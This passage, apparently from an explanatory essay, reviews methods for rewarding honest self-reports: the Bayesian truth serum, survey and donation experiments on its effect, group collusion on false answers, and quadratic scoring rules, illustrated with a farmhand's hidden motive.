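with a further payment for accurate predictions. (The average is a geometric one.) If everybody predicts that 20% of drivers will admit an aim and 30% do, an admission earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and a denial loses 0.13. The scheme relies on people treating their own case as evidence about others. Somebody who has chased birds should think it more common than the group does, and so should expect the truthful answer to do surprisingly well.

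John and colleagues tried this on 2,155 psychologists. The survey was anonymous, so the score determined a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. The share who admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted to claiming they had predicted an unexpected result rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. The dice study showed that more admissions are not always more accurate, but people have little reason to confess falsely to misconduct.

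It is less clear that the formula caused the increase, since the psychologists were told only that an algorithm would reward truthful answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such schemes and finds that most experiments on the truth serum tested this announcement and not the formula. The announcement seems to help. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would donate 77% when it was imaginary. When people asked about an imaginary donation were told that honesty would pay best, they said 47%. In another study, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for an imaginary one, and the announcement lowered the 81% only to 66%.

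Such schemes fit the farmhand poorly because they compare his answer with other people's, and nobody else has observed his motive. The learner could ask many drivers about their own drives, but this would work only if each man could infer something from his own motive about how common it is. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec recognised that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. It also shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons. The original scheme also needs a large group, and with three people, honesty is not always the best strategy.

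Groups can also find answers that earn them more than the truth. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which players paid under a related scheme soon coordinated on false reports, while people on a fixed payment were more truthful. No such scheme can correct someone who sincerely believes a false account of themselves, because it rewards them for saying what they believe.

A payment based on what happens later avoids the comparison with other people. The learner could ask the farmhand for the probability p that he will cross on the next morning without birds, and pay him 1 − (p − x)², where x is 1 if he crosses and 0 if he does not. If he expects to cross with probability 0.88, he earns most on average by saying 0.88. Lehmann notes that this remains true even if there is only a small chance that anyone will check. But a small chance shrinks the reward for honesty, while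 the blame for a frank answer stays the same. The farmhand also controls the result, so he can predict that he will cross and then do so to earn the payment.
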